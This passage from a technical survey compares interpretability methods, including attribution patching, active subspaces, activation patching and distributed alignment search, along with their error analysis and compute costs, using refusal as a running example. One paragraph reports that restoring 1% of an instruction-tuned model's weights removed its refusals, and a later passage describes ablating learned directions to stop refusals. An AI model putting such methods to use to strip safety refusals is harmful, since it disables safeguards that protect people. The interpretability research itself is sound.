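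The correction also takes too much compute. Zhang and Wang count at least two backward passes per head and prompt, and Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. The analysis of where the errors come from is therefore more useful than the correction.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the computation for real patches instead. On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. The paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining computation to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing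 time was used only to patch the components with the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% on a 32-billion-parameter model, where 256 patches cover about 1% of a layer's neurons. Errors can also recur across prompts. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, but for one model they raised it by 52% on indirect object identification.

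Another approach learns the scores by training. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for finding the parts of a model that perform a task. Gradient attribution and learned masks did best in that paper, and GIM later led on the benchmark's public test set. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested EAP-GP, which changes the path of EAP-IG to avoid saturated regions, and found that it did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both models.

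In September 2026, a learned mask took first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) choose a random number of components to keep at each training step, partly replace the others with donor activations, and adjust the components' scores by gradient descent to preserve the original output. They prove that a single training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients, so later steps build on a gradient attribution. The benchmark score rewards a large logit difference without an upper limit, so 5.6 does not mean a close match to the full model, as Arora and colleagues point out.

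The method was also trained on a judge's refusal ratings, using reinforcement learning. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before instruction tuning removed refusals while preserving the model's capabilities. This extends attribution to a score without a usable derivative, although the result concerns weights and does not identify a direction in the activations.

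### The average gradient and the matrix C

Attribution patching and active subspaces start from the same gradients and differ in how they combine them. Let $g$ be the gradient on a random prompt and $\bar g$ its average over prompts. Writing $g = \bar g + (g - \bar g)$ and multiplying out gives

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[g g^{\top}\big] = \bar g\,\bar g^{\top} + \mathbb{E}\big[(g - \bar g)(g - \bar g)^{\top}\big] = \bar g\,\bar g^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(g).$$

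The cross terms vanish because $g - \bar g$ averages to zero. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$v^{\top} C\, v = \big(v^{\top}\bar g\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(v^{\top} g\big),$$

so the mean squared slope along $v$ is the square of the average slope plus the variance of the slope. The average gradient contains only the first part.

If the gradients agree across prompts, little is lost. Let $\kappa$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\bar g$ and the leading eigenvector of $C$. The leading eigenvalue is at least $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, since that is a lower bound on the mean squared slope along $\bar g$. By the formula above, it is also at most $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2\cos^2\theta + \kappa$. Together these give

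$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{\kappa}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1% of $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, the two directions are less than 6 degrees apart, and no direction perpendicular to $\bar g$ has a mean squared slope above $\kappa$. The active subspace then adds almost nothing to the average gradient.

The average gradient misses a direction when the slope along it changes sign from prompt to prompt. Suppose that half the prompts have the gradient $(2, 1)$ and the other half $(2, -1)$. Then

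$$\bar g = (2, 0), \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score depends on the second coordinate at every prompt, but the second component of the average gradient is zero. If we replace the 1 and −1 with 3 and −3, the second coordinate direction becomes the leading eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 9, but $\bar g$ is still $(2, 0)$. The quadratic function in "The case for active subspaces" is the extreme case, where $\bar g$ is zero. Sign changes are a realistic worry in language models, since Shafran and Geva found directions that promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

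An analyst can check for this without computing eigenvectors. The ratio $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2$ is a lower bound on the share of the mean squared gradient that lies along $\bar g$. If every gradient has length one, the ratio equals the average cosine between the gradients of two independently drawn prompts. A ratio of 0.9 means one direction is nearly enough. With $N$ prompts, even unrelated gradients give a ratio of about $1/N$, so a value of 0.02 from 64 prompts is not evidence that the gradients agree. For a logit margin, the ratio should be higher in later layers, where fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output.

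Gao and colleagues both decomposed their normalized gradients to find a subspace and averaged them to get a single direction. "Whether the most sensitive directions are good for steering" compares the two as ways to control a model.

### Signed scores for single prompts

Defenders of attribution can accept the split of $C$ and argue that the averaging loses the missed directions, since the individual gradients contain them. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of attribution scores over prompt pairs for this reason. Averaging the squares of $\delta^{\top}g$ instead and dividing by twice the variance of the output score gives a first-order estimate of the swap index from the previous section. An analyst who stores the gradients can compute $C$ or any of these averages later, but cannot recover the individual gradients from $C$.

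Attribution patching can also help explain a model's behavior on a single prompt, whereas $C$ describes the prompt set as a whole and its eigenvectors have no sign. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about how to kill a process on a computer, and an engineer wants to know why. The engineer can use attribution patching with a donor prompt that says "stop" instead of "kill". The components with the most negative scores are then the most likely causes of the refusal. In the two-gradient example, lowering the second coordinate by 2 should lower the score by 2 on one half of the prompts and raise it by 2 on the other. $C$ assigns that coordinate a mean squared slope of 1, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

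An average over prompts can also hide a component that matters on only one of them. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components, including some that responded to one particular name. In safety work, the rare prompt may be the important one, for example if a model refuses every dangerous request in a test set except one.

The sign of the estimated effect is reliable only when the linear estimate is good, because a second-order term larger than the first-order term can reverse it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found such a reversal in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching gave a negative effect. For a single prompt and a short list of suspected components, checking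 each sign takes only one more run per component.

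## The case for causal patching

Every error figure in the previous section compares a gradient estimate with the effect of a real patch. The main argument for patching is that it tests control directly. A direction controls a behavior if changing the direction changes the behavior, and patching makes that change and runs the model. A classifier's accuracy can't show whether the behavior would change, and a gradient can show this only for very small changes.

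### One pair of prompts

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model. Take an invented example, with a refusal margin as the score $m$:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, "How do I make a bomb?", and store its activations. Suppose the margin is 4, so the model refuses.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, "How do I make a cake?". Suppose the margin is −6.
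3. Run the cake prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one from the bomb prompt. Suppose the margin is now 2.

The normalized effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2 - (-6)}{4 - (-6)} = 0.8 .$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The analyst repeats the third run for each layer, position or component of interest.

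A patch transfers only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A patch from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while a patch from the Italian version of the same prompt locates where it stores the language. The bomb and cake prompts differ in both topic and harmfulness. Comparing "How do I make a bomb?" with "How do I spot a bomb?" would hold the topic fixed.

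The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the refused prompt into the accepted one tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the model refuses only when two components both signal danger. Copying one of them into the cake prompt has no effect, because the other still signals safety, but replacing either one in the bomb prompt stops the refusal. If one danger signal is enough, copying either component into the cake prompt causes refusal, but replacing only one in the bomb prompt has no effect, so someone who tested only necessity would conclude that neither component matters. Transformers contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution.

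They also warn that patching results can be misread in two ways. An activation at layer 20 already contains the results of the first 19 layers, so a patch there can restore refusal even if the decision was made much earlier. A patch that merely damages the model can also look like a success. On the cake prompt, "Sure" has a high logit, and general damage tends to lower it, which raises the refusal margin. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the margin rose for this reason.

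### Zeros, averages and other prompts

The replacement value need not come from a second prompt. Suppose a component adds 6 to the refusal margin on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones, and the analyst intervenes on a harmful request:

- Setting the component to zero lowers the margin by 6.
- Setting it to its average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowers the margin by 1.
- Replacing it with its value on a harmless prompt, called resampling, lowers the margin by 2.

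Most of the first figure is unrelated to harm, because the component contributes at least 4 on every prompt. The other two figures reflect only the difference between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation and consider averages slightly more principled. They recommend resampling in most situations because it lets the analyst vary one property while holding others fixed, and it tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. Guo and colleagues compared swapping with zeroing and found that the choice can change a ranking completely.

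Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to its token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the effect of the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with word replacement. In GPT-2 small, the two methods also identified different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range and breaks some of its mechanisms, though they call their evidence tentative.

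### Swapping part of an activation

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything it contains. To test a few directions, the analyst swaps only the projection onto them. Let $h_B$ be the activation on the prompt that the model is running, called the base, and $h_A$ the activation on the donor. Let $V$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The patched activation is

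$$h_B' = h_B + V V^{\top}(h_A - h_B).$$

It matches the donor within the subspace and the base everywhere else.

In the invented example with the score $3a + b$, let the base be $(1, 2, 0)$ and the donor $(1, 5, 4)$. Swapping $b$ raises the score from 5 to 8. Swapping $c$ has no effect because the score doesn't depend on $c$, and swapping $a$ has no effect because both prompts have the same value of $a$. Subspace patching therefore tests a direction on the differences that prompts produce. Steering along $a$ would still change the score, but no swap between these prompts would reveal that.

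### Learning the directions from swaps

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate variable that the model computes, then learns $V$ by gradient descent on the results of swaps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the analyst first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the activations.

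For example, a model that answers multiple-choice questions may first compute the position of the correct option and then look up its letter. The analyst looks for the position variable as follows.

1. Form pairs of prompts and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the donor. If the correct option is second in the base and fourth in the donor, the answer should become the base's fourth letter.
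2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions $k$, and start with random directions.
3. Swap the subspace, run the rest of the model, and compute the loss $-\log p(y^{\star})$, where $y^{\star}$ is the answer from step 1.
4. Adjust $V$ to lower the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and repeat over many pairs.
5. On new pairs, count how often the patched model answers $y^{\star}$. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

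DAS and active subspaces both use backpropagation and both return a subspace. An active subspace summarizes how the score responds to small changes in the activation, and requires no theory of what the activation represents. DAS optimizes the effect of a full-sized swap, but the researcher must specify what each swap should do. For refusal, the simplest hypothesis is that the model should refuse whenever the donor request is harmful. DAS then searches for any subspace that transfers the decision when swapped, so we learn little from the result about how the model reaches that decision.

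The search can also be long. *PLOT* (2026) notes that DAS is accurate once someone has proposed a location, but that finding the location can require training and testing DAS at many layers and positions. The number of directions must also be chosen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids searching over that number by learning a mask that determines the subspace's size along with its directions.

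### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A successful subspace patch does not prove that the model normally uses the subspace. Makelov and colleagues show this using a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is causally disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

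Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output from 1 to 5, exactly as if $v$ carried the input. But the unit that actually carries it does not change. The two activations differ along $v$ because of the disconnected unit, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the dormant unit.

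Patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ shows the problem, since it lowers the output by 4. The two directions and the third unit have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which sum to the true change of 4. In ordinary use, the first two effects always cancel. The first-order variance index for single directions, from "The case for variance-based indices", does not detect this either, since it is 1 for all three directions.

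An optimizer will tend to find such directions. For a small patch, the effect along a direction $v$ of length one is $(v^{\top}\delta)(v^{\top}g)$, where $\delta$ is the donor activation minus the base activation and $g$ is the gradient. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $g$, replacing the whole activation has the effect $\lVert\delta\rVert\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$. The best single direction lies halfway between $\delta$ and $g$, and its effect is

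$$\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\;\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}.$$

The best direction has a larger effect than the whole swap unless $\delta$ and $g$ point the same way. With $\cos\theta = 0.2$, its effect is three times as large. When $\delta$ and $g$ are perpendicular, the whole swap has no effect, but the best direction still has a sizable one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden activation of the MLP in layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original logit difference. For the MLP, the unused part is the component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the component that three attention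 heads known to copy the names do not read.

| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect mostly disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The test used new names and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the effect. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect after Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

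The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the copying heads' attention scores, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along that gradient gives an effect of 111.5%. So in a case where researchers already understood the mechanism, the gradient and the learned direction were similar. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because every update at a token position passes through it. Still, patching the learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, as expected from the formula above.

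Larger comparisons confirm this inflation. *Whose Effect Is It?* re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks on which DAS had ranked first. DAS's median score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of replacing the whole activation, depending on model size. Other methods rarely scored above whole replacement, which is consistent with DAS exceeding it because its training rewards larger effects. On the benchmark's measure of selectivity, DAS scored above whole replacement only in the two smallest of nine models.

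Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The first objection has some force, since Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so nothing inside that network distinguishes an illusory direction from a faithful one. In GPT-2, though, the test with the whole MLP does not depend on the choice of axes, and it shows that the layer does not normally transmit the order of the names in a way that affects the answer.

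This may not matter for steering, because a direction with a dormant part still changes the output. But it gives the wrong location for the computation that normally determines the output, and removing the direction would leave that computation intact.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS restricts itself to linear subspaces. Models may encode some variables nonlinearly, so it is tempting to let a neural network transform the activation before the swap and transform it back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this map, the test means nothing. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, given these conditions:

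- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation at every layer.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.

Under the second condition, each input can be identified from its activation. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore identify both prompts, compute the algorithm's answer, and substitute an activation that makes the model give that answer. The map then does the computation that the analyst meant to find in the model.

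Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on indirect object identification. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which have not learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training. This favors linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

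Two tests help detect a map that computes the behavior itself instead of finding where the model computes it. The first is to repeat the search on a randomly initialized copy of the model, where a good result is a warning. The second is to test the map on material absent from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's accuracy fell sharply. Researchers studying refusal could similarly hold out whole categories of harm.

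### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is the closest thing to a shared comparison of patching and gradients. Its tasks cover indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, school science questions, and facts about cities, but none concerns safety. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

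One track asks each method to rank the connections between a model's components by importance. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked connections, called a circuit, and patches all the others with activations from a second prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a model $\mathcal{N}$ is

$$F(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

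where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. One benchmark score, CPR, is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better. The table gives CMD for the three cases in which exact patching was affordable.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
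|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Oddly, EAP-IG did best overall in the original paper, ahead of the exact patching it approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it takes so long. They add that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. The result therefore supports using gradients to rank components with little compute, but it doesn't show that gradients measure single effects better than patching does. The benchmark also uses patching to score every ranking.

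Methods in the second track find the features of an activation that encode a given variable, and are scored by interchange intervention accuracy. The table shows average results across layers for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best layer in brackets. Except for DAS and swapping the whole activation, each method learns which features to swap, choosing from a fixed set. The set is either the activation's own coordinates, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of the many features it has learned.

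| Features swapped | Position of answer, color questions | Position of answer, science questions | Country of a city | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
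| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS ranks first in every column, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis. No method in this comparison builds a subspace from averaged gradients, so the benchmark does not show how active subspaces would compare with DAS.

In later results, the ranking of methods depends on the score used. The learned mask by Arora and colleagues leads on CPR, but *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) attributes most of that lead to circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. Its own method, which accounts for interactions between components, does worse than the mask on CPR but better on CMD. On the second track, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear features. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes such gains hard to interpret without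 a test on a model with random weights.

### Checking a subspace from any source

Patching can also test a subspace that another method has found, whether from model gradients, a predictor's gradients or a difference of averages. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and let $\delta$ be the difference between donor and base activations on new prompts. The analyst splits the patch into two parts,

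$$\delta_{\parallel} = U U^{\top}\delta, \qquad \delta_{\perp} = \delta - \delta_{\parallel},$$

and compares the effects of adding $\delta$, the projection $\delta_{\parallel}$ and the remainder $\delta_{\perp}$. If the subspace carries the behavior, the projection should have most of the effect and the remainder little.

If the projection and the remainder each have nearly the full effect, either is enough, and removing the subspace may not remove the behavior. If neither has much effect, the behavior needs both. A projection with a larger effect than the whole patch suggests a dormant pathway, because the remainder must be counteracting it.

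Random subspaces of the same dimension provide a baseline, as in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which also gives DAS and the competing method the same number of dimensions. This baseline is easy to beat because a random 8-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation space contains on average 0.2% of the patch's squared length and, to first order, 0.2% of its effect. Gao and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they split a steering vector into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder, rescaled the two to equal length, and used random controls with a matched covariance.

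A leading gradient direction can pass this check even if the model normally uses a different direction. For the score $3a + b$, with standard deviations of 0.1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$ as before, suppose the donor differs from the base by 2 in $b$ and not at all in $a$. The whole patch raises the score by 2. The projection onto the gradient direction, $(3, 1, 0)/\sqrt{10}$, moves $a$ by 0.6 and $b$ by 0.2, which also raises the score by 2, and the remainder has no effect. But 90% of the projection's effect comes from moving $a$ by six standard deviations, although $a$ is the same in the donor and the base. For a linear score, the projection onto the gradient direction always reproduces the whole effect, so the check tests only whether the gradients accurately predict the score for full-sized changes and on new prompts.

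The analyst should therefore also measure how far each patch moves the activation relative to how much the activation normally varies. The covariance-weighted direction from "The case for active subspaces", here proportional to $(0.03, 4, 0)$, does much better on this measure. Patching along it raises the score by about 2.04 and moves $a$ by only 0.015.

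## What a stable estimate costs

The checks in the previous section test a given subspace on new prompts, but estimating from a different set of prompts might have produced a different subspace. More model runs reduce this uncertainty for all four methods, so the relevant measure is how many runs a method needs before its estimated subspace stops changing.

### How the error falls as gradients accumulate

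Constantine and Gleich worked out this number for active subspaces. They assume that the analyst draws $N$ inputs independently and computes the gradient at each, and that no gradient is longer than some bound $L$. Their first result limits the chance of overestimating the $i$-th eigenvalue of $C$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\mathbb{P}\big\{\hat\lambda_i \ge (1+\varepsilon)\lambda_i\big\} \le (m-i+1)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{-N\lambda_i\varepsilon^2}{4L^2}\Big).$$

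The dimension $m$ multiplies the right-hand side, while $N$ is in the exponent. To offset a larger $m$, $N$ therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of $m$. Doubling the dimension from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the natural logarithm from 8.3 to 9.0, so about 8% more gradients are enough. A similar bound covers underestimates. Together they show that

$$N \ge (\beta+1)\,\frac{4L^2}{\lambda_1\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_i}\Big)^2\log m$$

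gradients keep the relative error below $\varepsilon$, except with a probability of at most $2m^{-\beta}$. Small eigenvalues are expensive because of the squared ratio. By this bound, an eigenvalue one tenth as large as the first needs 100 times as many gradients for the same relative accuracy.

The error in the subspace also depends on the eigenvalue gap. Constantine and Gleich measure the distance between the true and the estimated subspace by the sine of the largest angle between them, which runs from 0 to 1. If the error in $\hat C$ is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the leading eigenvalue, then

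$$\text{distance} \le \frac{4\lambda_1\varepsilon}{\lambda_n - \lambda_{n+1}},$$

provided that $\varepsilon\lambda_1$ is no more than a fifth of the gap. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 8, 7.5, 1 and then smaller values, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The bound is 0.2 for the one-dimensional subspace, 0.8 for the two-dimensional one and 0.06 for the three-dimensional one. The largest of these subspaces is the easiest to estimate, because the biggest gap comes after the third eigenvalue.

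Whether a poorly determined subspace is a problem depends on its use. In this example, the true two-dimensional subspace captures 18 units of the mean squared gradient, and replacing its second eigenvector with the third reduces that to 17.5. This loss of about 3% matters little to someone who only wants directions with a large effect, but the estimated second direction is too unreliable to interpret or compare with another model's.

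The guarantees are also very cautious. Suppose the gradients have length one in 4,096 dimensions, the leading eigenvalue is 0.5 and the next is 0.1. The inequalities then require about 20,000 gradients to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the estimated leading direction is within 12 degrees of the true one. A first-order calculation of the typical error is more encouraging. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions,

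$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin^2\theta\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \ge 2}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(w_1^{\top}g)^2\,(w_j^{\top}g)^2\big]}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_j)^2}.$$

For these eigenvalues, the right-hand side is at most $1.6/N$ in any dimension, so the typical error with 133 gradients is about 6 degrees or less.

### The sampling rule and the bootstrap

An analyst does not know $L$ or the true eigenvalues in advance. Constantine and Gleich therefore recommend a simple rule,

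$$N = \alpha\,k\log m,$$

where $k$ is the number of eigenvalues to examine, $\alpha$ is between 2 and 10, and the logarithm is natural. They suggest setting $k$ a little higher than the largest subspace one could use, so that a gap after its last direction would be visible. The theorems motivate the logarithm, but $\alpha$ has to stand in for all the unknown quantities, so the rule carries no guarantee.

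On a quadratic function of 10 variables, with $k = 6$ and $\alpha = 2$, the rule gives 28 gradients, which were enough to estimate the eigenvalues closely. When the largest gap came after the third eigenvalue, the estimated three-dimensional subspace was more accurate than the one- and two-dimensional ones. On a physics simulation with 100 inputs, raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 10 reduced both the estimated error in the subspace and the spread of that estimate.

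To judge whether $N$ was large enough, Constantine and Gleich use the bootstrap, which reuses the stored gradients and needs no further model runs:

1. Choose $k$ and $N$, and a number of replicates between 100 and 10,000.
2. Compute the $N$ gradients, the matrix $\hat C$, and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
3. Draw $N$ gradients at random from the stored ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Compute the matrix and its eigenvectors again from this sample.
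4. Record the new eigenvalues. For each candidate dimension $n$, also record the distance between the new subspace and the original one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every replicate. The smallest and largest values of each eigenvalue form its interval, and the distances estimate the error in the subspace.
6. Plot the intervals and choose the dimension at the largest gap between them. If there is no visible gap, the function may have no active subspace of fewer than $k$ dimensions. Distances close to 1 mean that the estimate is poor.

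For a transformer, each replicate takes little computation, because the matrix of inner products between the $N$ gradients has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $\hat C$, up to a factor of $N$. With 133 gradients, one can decompose a 133-by-133 matrix instead of a 4,096-by-4,096 one.

A threshold, such as Gao and colleagues' 90% of the squared gradient, ensures that the subspace captures enough of the squared gradient, but the cutoff can fall between two nearly equal eigenvalues, where the subspace is poorly determined. It therefore makes sense to report both the captured share and the bootstrap distance.

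Constantine and Gleich warn that the bootstrap intervals may be biased, and that resampling cannot make up for gradients from an unrepresentative part of the input space. The bias can be severe when there are more dimensions than gradients. For example, if 133 unit-length gradients point in independent random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the eight leading eigenvectors of $\hat C$ capture about 8% of the squared length of those gradients, but only 0.2% for gradients on new prompts. The recipe for transformers therefore measures the captured share on separate prompts.

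### Counting prompts, not tokens

The theorems assume independent samples, but prompts in a safety dataset often are not. When Winninger merged five collections of harmful requests into 1,271 prompts, more than 100 were about cybersecurity and only a few were about topics such as self-harm. Ten rewordings of one hacking request give similar gradients and much less information than ten different requests. Winninger thinned the collection by grouping the prompts by meaning and keeping only the one nearest the center of each group.

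Gradients at different tokens of the same prompt are even more closely related, because they share a context and a score. Suppose an analyst takes gradients at $t$ tokens in each of $N$ prompts, and the entries of $gg^{\top}$ at two tokens of one prompt have a correlation of $\rho$. The effective number of independent samples is then

$$\frac{Nt}{1 + (t-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 prompts, 50 tokens each and a correlation of 0.5 between gradients from the same prompt, the 5,000 gradients carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. Taking more tokens per prompt cannot raise this above 200. The $N$ in the sampling rule should therefore be the number of prompts, and a bootstrap should resample whole prompts. Guo and colleagues do the equivalent for their swap index, keeping each pair's unaltered, swapped and zeroed scores together when they resample. If the prompts come from a few templates,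 the analyst should resample whole templates.

The bound on gradient length is also a problem, because a trained network's longest gradient is unknown and a few prompts may have gradients far longer than the rest. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a gradient 30 times the usual length. These prompts account for 47% of the mean squared gradient, but a random sample of 133 prompts has an 88% chance of containing none of them. With such a sample, the bootstrap distances would look small even though the estimate misses almost half of the mean squared gradient. Dividing each gradient by its length, as Gao and colleagues do, makes the bound hold with $L = 1$, but it changes the matrix the analyst is estimating.

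### A budget for one layer

For a single activation with 4,096 entries and a search for up to eight directions, the sampling rule gives 133 gradients with $\alpha = 2$ and 665 with $\alpha = 10$. The table compares this with the other methods, counting a backward pass as two forward passes, which is Nanda's estimate.

| Method | Model runs | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Active subspace, $k = 8$ | 133 to 665, forward and backward | 400 to 2,000 |
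| Attribution patching, 500 prompt pairs | 1,000 forward, 500 backward | 2,000 |
| Total Sobol indices for 8 chosen directions, 1,000 base samples | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Swapping and zeroing 24 groups, 500 pairs | 24,000, plus 500 unaltered | 24,500 |
| Subspace learned by gradient descent, 1,000 steps of 64 prompts | 64,000, forward and backward | 192,000 |
| Total Sobol indices for all 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 base samples | 4,097,000 | 4,097,000 |

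Estimating total Sobol indices with Jansen's formula takes, for each base sample, one run plus one more per input. Guo and colleagues used this design with 24 groups. The figures for the learned subspace are the ones Winninger gives for refusal cone optimization, which adjusts a set of directions until ablating them stops refusals and adding them causes refusals.

The gap between the first row and the last comes mostly from the number of runs each sample requires. Each sample needs a separate run for every group, whereas one backward pass gives the slope along all 4,096 coordinates. The number of samples matters less, because Guo and colleagues show that for $K$ groups and $M$ pairs, the largest error in any index shrinks like $\sqrt{\log K / M}$, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only as $\log K$. For a linear score with normal inputs, the relative standard error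 of an index is about $\sqrt{2/M}$, or 4.5% with 1,000 base samples, if we ignore the error in the estimated variance.

The run counts overstate the computation needed in one common case, where the analyst alters activations only at the last token of the prompt. In a decoder transformer, altering an activation affects only its own position and later ones, so the software can store its results for the earlier tokens and rerun only the last position through the remaining layers. With a 100-token prompt and a layer three quarters of the way up, an altered run takes about 1/400 of the computation of a full run. The 8,000 altered runs for eight directions then take about as much computation as 20 full runs, and the 4.1 million runs for all coordinates about as much as 10,000. Computing indices for single coordinates is therefore feasible, but still a poor choice because many features lie at an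 angle to the axes. The saving is much smaller if the score requires a full reply, because the model has to generate every token again after each change.

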